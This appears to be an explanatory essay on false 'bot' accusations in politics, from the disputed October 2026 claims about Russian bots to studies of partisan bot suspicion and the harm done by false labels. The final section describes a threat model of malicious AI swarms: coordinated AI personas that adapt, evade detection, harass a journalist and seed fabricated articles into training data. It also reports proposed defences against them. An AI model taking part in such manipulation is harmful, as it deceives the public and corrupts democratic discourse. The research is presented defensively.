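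Even a chart of the right kind of bot would have supported the argument only if Russian propaganda accounts depended on Yandex. As of 12 October, America 2.0 had seen no credible report that any known Russian operation ran on the company's servers. Trolls who type their own posts, as the Internet Research Agency's staff did, don't need a search company's data centre.

The AfD chart had no source, according to a Czech news report that America 2.0 summarises, and Zdechovský admitted that he should have checked it more thoroughly. Researchers found that some of the other graphs included an unfinished day, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). A chart of posts per day made at lunchtime will show a fall of about half on any date. The last strike was also on a Sunday, so a network that posts less at weekends would have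 dipped anyway.

### What researchers found

Several groups that follow Russian influence operations checked whether the accounts had gone quiet. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, examined the claims about the AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK, and found no notable decline (*Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*). LetsData, a Ukrainian company that monitors disinformation, found that the Russia-linked networks it tracks had kept to their usual weekly pattern of activity (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One of those networks had previously spread fake copies of the German newspaper *Die Welt* and was now promoting a fake site of Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. The story sounded plausible partly because these operations are real.

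Cloudflare re-examined its data and reported in *Yandex outage* (2026) that search crawling had stopped but malicious bots had moved to other networks. The technology site Tom's Hardware, which had run the headline *Russia's Yandex bot traffic nearly eliminated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*, then ran *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex*. The second headline corrected the claim that bot traffic had nearly disappeared, but it still confused bots that attack websites with bots that post propaganda, since it described 170 million "automated attacks" as disinformation traffic.

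The best evidence that the strikes did slow Russian bots came a month later. CAT-UA, a Ukrainian research group, tracked pro-Kremlin messaging on five topics and found less of it on three topics on 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes halted two of the data centres. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, calls these indirect signs of a partial dip.

That is weak evidence. If each topic were as likely to fall as to rise each day, and the topics moved independently, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. Topics in the news tend to rise and fall together, which makes such a coincidence more likely. Real people could also have sent fewer messages, because the outage disrupted payments, taxis and other services that Russians use every day. The finding is consistent with a small or brief effect, but it doesn't support the claim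 that the bots went silent.

### Why it was easy to believe

DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that the story had a real event and an authentic chart behind it, but much of the rest was anecdote. People reported calmer replies and fewer suspicious accounts, but these were impressions rather than measurements. DiResta also blames the platforms for giving researchers less data, which makes false claims like this one harder to check. Holnburger makes a similar complaint about Europe, where the procedure for requesting data under the Digital Services Act is slow and platforms often refuse, so it is little help with a rumour that spreads in a weekend.

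The word "bot" caused much of the confusion because it covers both a search crawler and a troll account, which Facciani (2026) calls one big problem in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*. But confusion alone would not explain why so many people were pleased with the mistake. Holnburger also blames wishful thinking, and experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, said that people had started to "see what they wanted to see".

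The people who saw bots where there were none wanted to believe they had fewer opponents than it seemed. Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, worries that blaming foreign campaigns for online hostility makes it harder to deal with its other causes, such as poor moderation. Heer writes that many of the people who spread lies and hate are "our neighbours right here at home".

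People also found the belief hard to disprove from their own feeds. Someone who has just heard that the trolls are gone will notice an afternoon of polite replies, and can blame a rude one on a bot that survived. Few people had counted the hostile replies they received the week before, so most had no figure to compare with.

### Experiments on suspicion

The October episode can't show how much of this comes from politics, because nobody knows what those users would have believed about their own side. Researchers can test this in experiments by showing the same accounts to people with opposing political views.

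In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to look at 24 Twitter accounts and decide whether each was a human or a social bot. Only participants who were more familiar with Twitter saw accounts with opposing opinions as more bot-like, and they did so whether or not the account was ambiguous. The researchers had expected to find this bias among participants in general, especially for ambiguous accounts. Participants also found accounts they agreed with more credible, which seems to be part of why they took them for people.

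Experience made things worse, possibly because newcomers don't know what a bot is supposed to look like, while regular users have a stereotype in mind and can recognise the other side's slogans at a glance. But the effect appeared in only part of a sample of 151 and could easily be a fluke, so it matters whether other teams found something similar.

In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 656 people to judge whether accounts that looked conservative or liberal were bots or people. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots, and Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. Participants in general found the conservative accounts harder to judge, and Republicans did worse overall.

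Both mistakes are convenient for the person making them. By taking real conservatives for bots, Democrats could think the conservative crowd was smaller than it was, and by taking conservative bots for real people, Republicans could think it was larger. A partisan who wants to find bots may therefore raise false alarms about opponents and miss real bots on their own side.

In *Political Bot Bias in the Perception of Online Discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) studied judgments of posts instead of whole accounts. They also found that people were more likely to attribute political posts to bots when the posts went against their own views.

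None of this proves that the judges were unreasonable. Someone who believes, perhaps correctly, that one party uses more bots has a reason to be more suspicious of that party's supporters. That suspicion is a bias only if it goes further than the facts justify. The 2021 experiment by Yan and colleagues is more informative here because it scored people's answers as right or wrong, though its results depend on the accuracy of its labels.

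Beliefs about how common bots are also matter. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), also by Yan and colleagues, participants tended to overestimate the share of bots and to think that bots influenced other people more easily than themselves, a belief known as the third-person effect. After exposure to bots, both tendencies grew stronger, and participants became less confident in their ability to recognise bots and came to favour stricter regulation.

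Whether people overestimate the share of bots depends on the true share, which the dispute between Musk and Twitter left unsettled. But whatever the true share is, participants had no good reason to raise their estimates after seeing a handful of bots chosen by an experimenter, because those bots weren't evidence of how many there are on Twitter.

People who think bots are common find any sign of automation more convincing, just as they put more trust in a detector's flag. Warnings about bots could therefore cause false alarms, even if every warning is true, by making bots seem more common.

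### A million private suspicions

Logs from the bot detector Botometer show which accounts people chose to check, whereas participants in an experiment judge the accounts they are given. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed the logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Most of the 251 million queries came from programs running through long lists, so Elmas removed users who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day, and then those whose queries typically came less than ten seconds apart. This left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts, with repeat checks of an account by the same person on the same day counted as one.

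Elmas compared these accounts with a sample of those tweeting at the time.

| | Accounts people checked | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Verified by Twitter | 4.6% | 0.35% |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| No more than 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median number of tweets ever posted | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Name ending in a long string of digits | 9.6% | 8.8% |
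| Tweeting mainly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

People who used Botometer mostly checked established accounts with more followers than usual and a long record of posts. These accounts don't fit the popular image of a bot, which is a new account with few followers and a name like "John95197683". Names that Twitter had generated automatically were barely more common among the checked accounts than in the comparison sample.

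Checked accounts were also more political. Words and hashtags about politics, cryptocurrency, self-promotion and giveaways were 1.8 to 12.9 times as common in their profiles and tweets as in the comparison sample, while terms used by fans of sport and entertainment were at most about half as common. The hashtags that most distinguished the profiles of checked accounts included #maga and #resist. Hashtags for K-pop groups such as BTS were typical of accounts that people did not check.

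This is surprising because fan accounts post a great deal, repeat themselves and hide their owners' names, all of which people associate with bots. Elmas takes the contrast as a sign that people suspect accounts more for what they argue for than for how automated they look, but considers two other explanations. People may already assume that fan accounts are bots and see no need to check them, though then they should also have ignored accounts with computer-generated names. Alternatively, many of Botometer's users were English speakers interested in politics, who may seldom come across K-pop fans, and the logs can't rule that out. The logs also can't show that having many followers makes an account look suspicious, because an account that more people see has more chances of being checked.

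The logs also don't record the politics of the person checking, so they can't confirm the experiments directly, but they do include some users' reasons for their judgments. After a check, Botometer let users label the account as a bot, a human or a cyborg (partly automated) and explain why, and 5,710 did. Political content was cited in 12.9% of the explanations for "bot" and 28.7% of those for "cyborg", although having political opinions is not evidence of automation. Others cited better evidence, such as the rate of posting or several accounts acting together. A detector that scores one account at a time can't detect such coordination. Of the explanations for "human", 88% cited the identity of the account's owner, for instance that it was the user or someone they knew.

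Botometer did not rate most of the accounts people checked as likely bots. The median score at the first check was 0.35 out of 1. About 31.5% of the accounts scored 0.2 or less, which users usually take to mean human, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. These scores are unreliable for any single account, and people may have checked some accounts out of curiosity rather than suspicion. But the scores suggest that in this group, too, ordinary people outnumbered obvious bots.

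### When many people suspect the same account

About 85% of the accounts were checked only once. Elmas separately analysed the 801 that at least five different people had checked on a single day, and suspicion looks most informative for these accounts. Their median score was 0.63. Elmas found that by August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general.

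After adjusting for Botometer score, followers, number of tweets, political content and date, the accounts that had drawn a crowd had 2.28 times the odds of suspension (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.91). Their chance of suspension was about 1.7 times as high, at 22.3% against 12.9%. The odds ratio was almost the same without the adjustments, at 2.31, so the crowd's attention seems to provide some information that the Botometer score doesn't. This fits the experiment on the small research network, in which an account was more likely to be a bot the more people reported it.

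A suspension does not prove that an account was a bot. The people who checked an account may also have reported it, so their suspicion could have helped cause the suspension that seems to confirm it. Elmas says the study does not establish that suspicion causes suspension or silence. More than three-quarters of the accounts that many people checked were not suspended, though some of these had been deleted or deactivated, and others may be bots that the platform missed.

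The kind of crowd also matters. From 12 to 15 January 2023, between five and fifteen people checked each of 212 obscure accounts, nearly all with the computer-generated names common among spam and cryptocurrency bots. This looks like a competent bot hunt, and it supplied about a quarter of the 801 accounts. If most of these were later suspended, that hunt alone would explain a large part of the difference, although the adjustment for date should remove some of it.

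Other accounts drew many checks when their owners were in the news. The most people to check one account in a day was 217, for Elon Musk's on 5 August 2022, in the week when his claims about Twitter's bots were in the headlines. In October 2022 Musk blamed a "bot attack" when a poll on his peace plan for Ukraine went against him. Later that month there was a cluster of checks on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky who had publicly opposed the plan. The two events were nearly three weeks apart, so the evidence for a link is weak. Over the whole period, checks tended to be more frequent when more people were searching Google for "twitter bots", but the two did not rise and fall together from month to month.

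The crowds also reacted to different kinds of behaviour. Of the targets whose tweets from that day Elmas could see, 69.2% were mostly reposting other people's messages. Those who were mostly replying, usually in long arguments, had the lowest bot scores, with a median of 0.48. Elmas suggests that the combative opponents that crowds check are usually human. A median near the middle of the scale is weak support for "usually", but an account that argued back for hours was unlikely to be a program, at least before language models became good at conversation.

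When many people suspect the same account, their suspicion is informative if they have noticed different things about it. The crowd that celebrated the silence of Russia's bots in October 2026 was much larger than any in Botometer's logs, but many of the people in it were looking at the same two charts.

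## How is the word "bot" used against political opponents?

The people who celebrated the silence of Russia's bots were mostly talking about strangers in general, but Twitter users also called each other bots directly, millions of times. In *You Are a Bot!*, the first large-scale study of these accusations, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2024) concluded that the word had largely stopped describing automation and had become a way to deny that an opponent was human.

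### Nine million accusations

Assenmacher and colleagues collected all 22.3 million English-language replies containing the word "bot" that were posted from April 2007 to December 2022 and were still on Twitter. Many accused nobody ("I am a bot"), so two annotators sorted 2,000 replies by hand, and the researchers trained a language model on the results. The model labelled 9.07 million replies in the full collection as accusations. In a test, 93.5% of the replies it labelled this way were accusations.

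Before 2017, on average 17.4% of each year's "bot" replies were accusations. From 2017 the average was 46.3%. To see what the accusers meant, Assenmacher and colleagues trained a program that learns which words people use in similar contexts, and looked up the words closest to "bot". This is a selection:

| Period | Words closest to "bot" in accusations |
|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | software, script, machine, database, program |
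| 2017 | troll, idiot, moron, tool, paid |
| 2019 | troll, idiot, stooge, caricature, Russian |
| 2022 | propagandist, operative, foreigner, simpleton, Chinese |

The posts that provoked the accusations changed too. In the early years, people called an account a bot if it posted "follow me i follow you", or if it belonged to a company that answered every complaint with the same sentence. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of similar posts that drew the accusation were about politics, including Covid vaccines and the contest between Biden and Trump. Most of the other seven consisted of posts by users who had called someone a bot and were called one in return.

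For 1,540 pairs of American users, the researchers could estimate both people's politics from the accounts they followed. Most accusations came from left-leaning users and targeted right-leaning ones. Accusations among left-leaning users were more common than among right-leaning users, who seldom accused each other. These accusations all date from after 2016, when American news often reported that Russian bots were supporting Trump, so the pattern may not hold for other periods or countries.

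Assenmacher and colleagues also looked up the Botometer scores of 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused directly. More of them had low, human-like scores than high ones. Accounts accused before 2017 scored much higher than those accused later, and the drop came suddenly at the start of that year. Before then, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Afterwards the correlation was only 0.08.

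We can't tell from this how many of the accusations were false. Botometer rated the accounts years after many of the accusations, and it tends to give dormant accounts high scores, so some accounts accused early on may have scored high only because their owners had since left Twitter. (That would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop.) In more than a third of the direct accusations, the accused account or its post had disappeared, so bots that Twitter had removed are missing from the data.

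The result contrasts with Elmas's finding that accounts were more likely to be suspended later if several people had checked them with Botometer on the same day. People who look up an account in private presumably want to know whether it is a bot, while those who reply "bot" in public may only want others to read the reply. Assenmacher and colleagues advise against using public "bot" replies to train or test bot detectors.

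### Other languages

Fröhling, Li and Assenmacher repeated the study in nine languages in *Multilingual Bot Accusations*. In French, German and Turkish, "bot" turned from a technical term into a political insult, as it had in English. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, it kept its technical meaning, and Japanese and Korean users often applied it to opponents in video games. In Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, it was already an insult when the data began in 2011. One Russian user complained in 2012 about an "unrealistically stupid bot" promoting the glamour of Putin's parties.

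These comparisons are rougher than the English ones. About a quarter of the replies the software counted as accusations were not accusations, and in Korean the share was about half. The German results had a further problem, because "bot" is also German for "offered".

### Two ways to read an Israeli crowd

The Israeli election of April 2019 shows how both sides can use the word. Yoav Halperin, a media researcher, read 525 comments mentioning bots under Israeli politicians' Facebook posts. According to Assenmacher and colleagues' summary, Halperin found that commenters understood the word in very different ways, and that partisans used it to "belittle and delegitimize human right-wingers". The sample was small and came from one campaign, as Halperin acknowledged.

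Halperin also interviewed people who ran political Facebook groups, according to notes on a talk about the interviews (Bruns, 2019, *User Engagement with ‘Fake News’ in Israeli Politics*). Those on the left said that bots and fake accounts made the right look bigger than it was, which discouraged left-wing users from speaking up. This claim let them reassure their supporters that Facebook did not reflect the country. Those on the right thought this was a delusion among people who could not accept being in the minority, and they took the accusation as confirmation that the right was winning.

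Each side's reading let it avoid an unwelcome possibility, since the left didn't have to believe the crowd was real and the right didn't have to ask whether some of it was fake.

Prime Minister Netanyahu used the confusion over the word when he responded to the report on a network of his online supporters. On 1 April he invited one of them, Giora Ezra, to the podium at a press conference. *The Sisyphean pursuit of truth*, an opinion piece in Ynet, quotes him introducing Ezra, who called himself "Captain George", as "a flesh and blood human being". But Ezra was suspected of running many fake profiles, which a real person can do by hand. Davidovich (2019), in *Go fake yourself*, noted that Likud insisted its bots were real although nobody had said it used bots. A politician accused of using sockpuppets can thus respond as if accused of using bots, which is easier to disprove.

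### Why the accusation works

Suppose Daisy Fields, the retired nurse, writes that her local hospital has too few beds, and someone replies "bot". The discussion is now about Daisy, and her opponent doesn't have to say anything about beds or even find out how many there are. She has to either talk about herself or stay silent, which readers may take as confirmation.

Daisy will also struggle to prove that she is human. In Assenmacher and colleagues' data, one of the early posts that drew accusations just repeated "i'm a human". Someone running a bot could steal a photograph or invent a detailed life story. Daisy could publish her name and address, but she would be giving up her privacy to satisfy a stranger who had offered no evidence.

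The accusation is even harder to answer when it is made against a crowd. In January 2026 Israel's Channel 12 reported that about half of the politically active accounts on Israeli social media were bots, according to QOSHE's *Netanyahu, allies using armies of bots to influence social media discourse* (2026). Anyone who believes this can dismiss half the apparent support for any post they dislike. A user who proves she is real removes only one account from the suspected total, and her opponents can still say the others are bots.

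Calling people bots is useful to governments. Twitter's *Bot or not* (May 2020) describes the word as a tool that "those in positions of political power" use to tarnish the views of people who disagree with them, and to explain away unfavourable public opinion. According to Social Media Today, Nick Pickles and Yoel Roth wrote the statement. Roth had earlier wanted to expose the list behind Hamilton 68.

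They argued that the usual signs of a bot have ordinary explanations. A name ending in a string of digits is often one that Twitter suggested because the user's preferred name was taken. An account with no photograph or location may belong to a dissident. Friends who post about the environment on the same day are "active citizens", not political bots, and someone who tweets 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may simply be a football fan.

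Twitter had an interest in saying this because outside estimates of its bots embarrassed it and it was resisting calls to label bot accounts. Twitter also named no politician, so its statement can't show how common the tactic was. But there are well-documented examples.

### "We are not bots"

In 2018 the European Parliament was debating a copyright directive whose Article 13 would make platforms such as YouTube responsible for infringing uploads. Opponents said this would force platforms to install "upload filters" that would also block legitimate quotation and parody. They wrote to members of the Parliament (MEPs) in large numbers.

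In June 2018 a group of MEPs told colleagues not to give in to "spam campaigns and misinformation funded by the US tech giants", according to *MEP's email claims that Copyright Directive criticisms are "factually incorrect"* (2018), a note from CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. The group included Axel Voss, who was steering the EU's Copyright Directive through Parliament. In a statement quoted by the news site Lovin Malta, MEPs said that the campaign "does not originate from genuinely concerned citizens".

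On 5 July 2018 the European Parliament voted by 318 to 278 to reopen the text of the copyright reform. The Register's *European Parliament balks at copyright reform vote* (2018) reported that Voss said he had received 60,000 emails generated by bots. Another MEP, Jean-Marie Cavada, had received almost 40,000. He said the campaign's website did not require a valid email address and dozens of messages sometimes arrived in a minute, so robots were probably sending them, "which luckily makes this movement lose credibility".

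There was some evidence of abuse. The Register found at least one Russian bot using the campaign's tools. David Lowery, a musician who campaigned for the directive, signed the petition hundreds of times from the United States to show that nothing prevented it. He also noticed thousands of Spanish accounts tweeting about Article 13 at 5.30 am. The Trichordist's *EU MEPs Hacked* (2018), from an artists' rights blog that supported the directive, estimated that more than half of the tweets under one hashtag came from sockpuppets. Its warning signs included new accounts, few followers and profiles made up mostly of reposts. It also reported that five out of six tweets addressed to Voss were identical.

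Some of this deserved investigation, especially the Spanish accounts. But Lowery's test showed only that one person could sign hundreds of times, not how many people did. Identical tweets are normal when a campaign gives supporters a ready-made message. The number of emails isn't suspicious either. By February 2019 a petition against Article 13 had nearly five million signatures, according to Techdirt. Even if many of those were false, a few percent of the real signatories could have filled both men's inboxes.

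That month the German MEP Sven Schulze complained on Twitter that all the messages he was getting about Article 13 came from Gmail accounts, and asked Google whether this "fake" action was really necessary. Techdirt's *German Politician Thinks Gmail Constituent Messages Are All Faked By Google* (2019) pointed out that 1.5 billion people used Gmail. Many Germans use other providers, so messages only from Gmail addresses would be slightly odd, and might mean that someone had registered addresses in bulk. They would not be evidence that Google was involved, because anyone can open a Gmail account.

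The European Commission, which had proposed the directive, published an article that called its critics a "mob", then withdrew it, according to CREATe's *Controversy over European Commission “mob” comment* (2019).

The opponents then held street protests. At a demonstration in Cologne in February, one sign read "But we are all just bots", and a participant called the event "a real fake action", according to Techdirt's *As EU Politicians Insist That It's All Just 'Bots' And 'Astroturf'* (2019). The organisers of a demonstration in Berlin on 2 March had expected 500 people and estimated that about 5,000 came. Some protesters sang "Wir sind keine Bots" ("We are not bots"), which a YouTuber had released the day before, according to Global Voices' *We are not bots* (2019).

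On 23 March there were 40 rallies in Germany alone. Police counted 40,000 people in Munich and 10,000 in Berlin, where the organisers counted 30,000, according to DW's *Europe-wide protests over EU copyright reform* (2019). Techdirt's *Huge Protests Across Europe Protest Article 13* (2019) reported that a politician then said the protesters had been paid. The claim of a hidden sponsor thus replaced the failed claim of automation. The Parliament passed the directive three days after the rallies.

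The marches disproved the claim that concerned citizens were not behind the campaign, but they could not show who had sent the emails, some of which may well have come from scripts. Techdirt, which opposed the directive, called the accusation a strategic mistake. The accusation also gave the protesters their slogan.

### Cuba and Mexico

On 11 July 2021 thousands of Cubans demonstrated in dozens of towns over shortages, power cuts and the lack of political freedom. Two days later the foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, blamed an online campaign under the hashtag #SOSCuba, which he said had mostly come from the United States and used automated systems. He relied on a Spanish analyst, Julián Macías Tovar, who had found an account in Spain that posted more than a thousand tweets in two days. At times it reposted five messages a second.

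Nobody can do that by hand, so there was real automation, but it only shows that someone had amplified the hashtag. The people in the streets were visibly human, and they knew about the power cuts first-hand. Rodríguez's evidence was better than Schulze's, but it supported a much smaller claim than the one he made. There were fake accounts on the government's side too. In February 2023 Meta removed a network that it linked to the Cuban government and that had praised the government and attacked its critics.

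Mexico's case is more mixed. After gunmen killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, in November 2025, organisers using the name "Generation Z" called a march for 15 November. President Claudia Sheinbaum accused right-wing parties of infiltrating the movement and using bots to increase attendance. Her government presented an analysis estimating that the online promotion cost about 90 million pesos, roughly five million dollars.

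She had a point about the politics. A former president, Vicente Fox, and the billionaire Ricardo Salinas Pliego had publicly supported the march, some young influencers had withdrawn, and many of those who came were not young. But while bots can promote a march, the authorities themselves counted about 17,000 people marching in Mexico City. A list of the accounts that promoted the march doesn't show which were automated or why people came, and the marchers had a recent murder to protest. The Chilean report that found K-pop among the influences on protesters had the same weakness, because data on who was talking online didn't show why people were in the street.

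### The false Russians of Alabama

Sometimes people set up fake accounts themselves and then accuse an opponent of using bots. In October 2017 thousands of accounts, many with Russian names or profiles in Russian, began following Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in a special election for the US Senate in Alabama. National newspapers reported the new followers, and Moore's campaign blamed Democrats.

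In December 2018 The New York Times obtained an internal report on a secret project by Democratic-leaning operatives to influence the 2017 Alabama Senate race. The report described an "elaborate 'false flag' operation" that planted the idea that a Russian botnet was amplifying Roy Moore's campaign, and credited the project with "radicalizing Democrats with a Russian bot scandal". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, funded the project, which cost about $100,000. He apologised and said he had not known what his money was paying for.

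One participant was Jonathon Morgan, head of the cybersecurity company New Knowledge, who had also helped build the Hamilton 68 dashboard. Morgan called the work a small experiment to understand how such tactics worked, and said the botnet did not "ring a bell". It is unclear from the internal report whether the project bought the followers. The report may take credit for followers the operatives had only noticed, because people who sell influence have reason to exaggerate it. It is fairly certain that the operatives exploited the story of Moore's Russian followers, but less certain that they created the followers.

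Moore lost by about 22,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million. An operation of this size is unlikely to have decided the result, and accusations of sexual misconduct with teenagers got far more attention. But the operation cost very little. Anyone can buy followers for someone else's account, so an account's followers are poor evidence about its owner.

### When the accusation is true

Accusations of automation or fakery still deserve attention. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them in favor of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old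 student had generated 7.7 million opposing repeal, using invented names.

Anyone who said in 2017 that most of the public response on both sides was fake would have been right. Investigators could establish this because they obtained records from the companies that had produced the comments. Cavada, by contrast, had inferred robots from a website's failure to check email addresses, which shows only that cheating was possible. Measuring how much cheating took place requires records or replies from a random sample of the supposed senders.

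Few readers can obtain records, but they can ask whether the evidence would look any different if the crowd were real. Repetition usually looks the same either way. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, a study of Reddit, point out that people also post repetitively by hand, for various reasons. Five reposts a second is much stronger evidence of a bot, because no person can repost that fast.

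Channel 12's report falls somewhere between the two. It said that bots liked and shared Netanyahu's posts almost immediately after he uploaded them, so that the platforms would recommend them to more people. An eager supporter with notifications on might also like a five-minute video before watching it, but eagerness would hardly explain hundreds of accounts doing so within seconds, on post after post and at all hours. That pattern would be good evidence about those accounts, but not about half of the politically active accounts in the country.

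Readers can also check whether the accuser has switched claims, for instance from who paid for a website to who wrote the letters. An honest accuser should be able to say roughly how many of the accounts are fake and what would change their mind.

Even a correct accusation that someone is a bot does not refute their argument. If a program had written Daisy's post about the hospital, readers would have reason to discount any claim that rested on her experience as a nurse, but the hospital would still have the same number of beds.

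## What does a false label cost, and can it be undone?

When a stranger replies "bot" to Daisy Fields's post about hospital beds, she may lose an argument. If a platform decides she is a bot, she can lose her account, and if a newspaper or a government calls her one, the accusation may persist even after a correction.

### What the accused lose

A ban can cut people off from friends, saved memories and sometimes their income, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre is an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms, but not X. It began accepting complaints about suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026.

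The faulty spam filter that X blamed for its mistakes in March 2026 ran for about 12 hours, and X later restored 99% of the accounts it had wrongly flagged, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. X didn't say how many accounts it had flagged, so nobody outside the company knows how many people make up the other 1%. Some users complained of emails announcing a restoration that had not happened. Another user said that X had locked an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months, which a 12-hour bug can't explain. PiunikaWeb also described appeal rejections that arrived almost instantly.

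Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale* notes that X has not said how many human users its recent clean-up caught. X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024, according to the security company Bitdefender. X has about 300 million monthly users, so most of those accounts can't have belonged to active real people. But if even one suspension in a thousand was a mistake, X would have wrongly suspended 800,000 people.

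Disabling an account can also harm people other than its owner. In a comment submitted for the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), one American wrote that community organisers use Instagram to share legal and health advice with immigrant families, who lose it when Meta disables an account. This is one person's claim, and the Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, published it without endorsing it.

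Harassment and reprisals are harder to document than suspensions, partly because the people most at risk have good reason not to complain in public. The danger is clearest in war. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as its examples, argues that conflict blurs the lines between civic expression, political mobilisation and coordinated manipulation. In such a setting, an official who labels a campaigner's account as enemy manipulation is accusing her of taking part in the conflict. Even if nobody arrests her, she may stop posting.

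### What everyone else loses

Suppose 600 real people write to a council opposing the closure of Daisy's hospital, and 400 write in favour. A councillor who dismisses half of the opponents as bots counts 300 opposed and 400 in favour, and wrongly concludes that most of the writers support the closure. If he dismissed the same share of both sides, the balance would stay the same, but the experiments on partisan suspicion give little reason to expect that. A researcher who miscounts bots can misjudge a whole country's opinion in the same way.

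Talk of online manipulation may also lower people's opinion of democracy. Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett surveyed Americans eight times around the 2020 election, according to Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*. People who thought misinformation was more widespread, or more persuasive to others, were less satisfied with how democracy works. The survey alone can't show which causes which, since dissatisfied people could believe worse things about the internet. In an experiment the researchers ran during the 2022 midterms, people who read messages about online misinformation reported less satisfaction than a control group, even when the message described misinformation as relatively rare.

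The study was about misinformation, not bots, though the two worries are similar. If the result carries over, warnings about covert campaigns do this harm even when they are true, and false warnings have no benefit to offset it.

False alarms also weaken later warnings. Suppose one suspicious crowd in five is a real operation and the rest are genuine movements. If a watchdog warns the public about 80% of the operations and 5% of the movements, a crowd it warns about has an 80% chance of being an operation. If it warned about 40% of the movements instead, the chance would be only 33%. The public would then be right to doubt its warnings, including the correct ones.

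### Is it an injustice to call someone a bot?

Being falsely labelled a bot looks a lot like a wrong that the philosopher Miranda Fricker named in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Prejudice is part of the definition. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, calls the result an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit" and explains that Fricker holds the hearer culpable both ethically and as a judge of evidence.

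A partisan who calls Daisy a bot because she supports a rival party fits the definition fairly well, but an investigator who weighs good evidence without prejudice and mistakenly reaches the same conclusion does not, although Daisy may lose just as much.

Software is a harder case because it has no prejudices. But the people who rely on it can know that it makes more mistakes about some groups, as AI-text detectors did about non-native English speakers. A university that knows this and still trusts a detector's result over the account of a student from one of those groups is giving her less credibility because she belongs to it. It's hard to see why using software should excuse the university.

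Some politicians know that the protesters are real and call them bots anyway. They lie so that other people will disbelieve the protesters, which makes their offence closer to slander.

Calling someone a bot may still be worse than ordinary disbelief. Readers who think Daisy is a liar or a paid troll can ask her what she saw at the hospital and check her answer, but readers who think a program wrote the post have no witness to question and will take anything she adds as more output. Fricker and Law discussed something close to this in an interview, where Fricker said that the most severe testimonial injustices are forms of silencing, in which it is "as if the person hasn't said anything at all". The theory can therefore already include the literal accusation as an extreme case. The accusation also gives hearers an excuse, because they can present their refusal to listen as a technical finding.

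But people often don't mean it literally, since "bot" has become an insult much like "idiot", which implies that the target is a person. The prejudices that concern Fricker most, such as racism, also affect a person at school, at work and at the doctor's surgery, whereas Daisy's neighbours know that she exists. Taken literally, the accusation denies that someone is a person at all, but for most people it has little effect. It does more damage when whoever believes it controls something the person needs, such as an account or a degree, or when people believe it about a crowd and so don't bother to ask what the crowd thinks.

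### What a missed operation costs

Platforms have to weigh the harm of false alarms against the danger of acting too late. The strongest recent case for acting early is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), including Filippo Menczer, who helped build Botometer. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

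They concede that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which was run by people. One percent of users saw 70% of what the agency posted. They argue that the cost and pace of human labour held the agency back, whereas one operator could run thousands of AI personas, test many versions of a message and keep whatever worked. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices could shift opinion even if no single post was persuasive.

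The argument is most convincing for irreversible harms, which banning the swarm a month later would not repair. A swarm could harass a journalist so heavily that she leaves public life before investigators have distinguished the campaign from real criticism. Fabricated articles could enter the training data of language models and stay there after the platform has deleted the accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously on live traffic, looking for unlikely coordination rather than judging whether posts are true. They say they want to make attacks more expensive, since they don't think anyone can stop every attack. They also want independent audits and prompt notices to users whom a detector flags, so that mistakes come to light.

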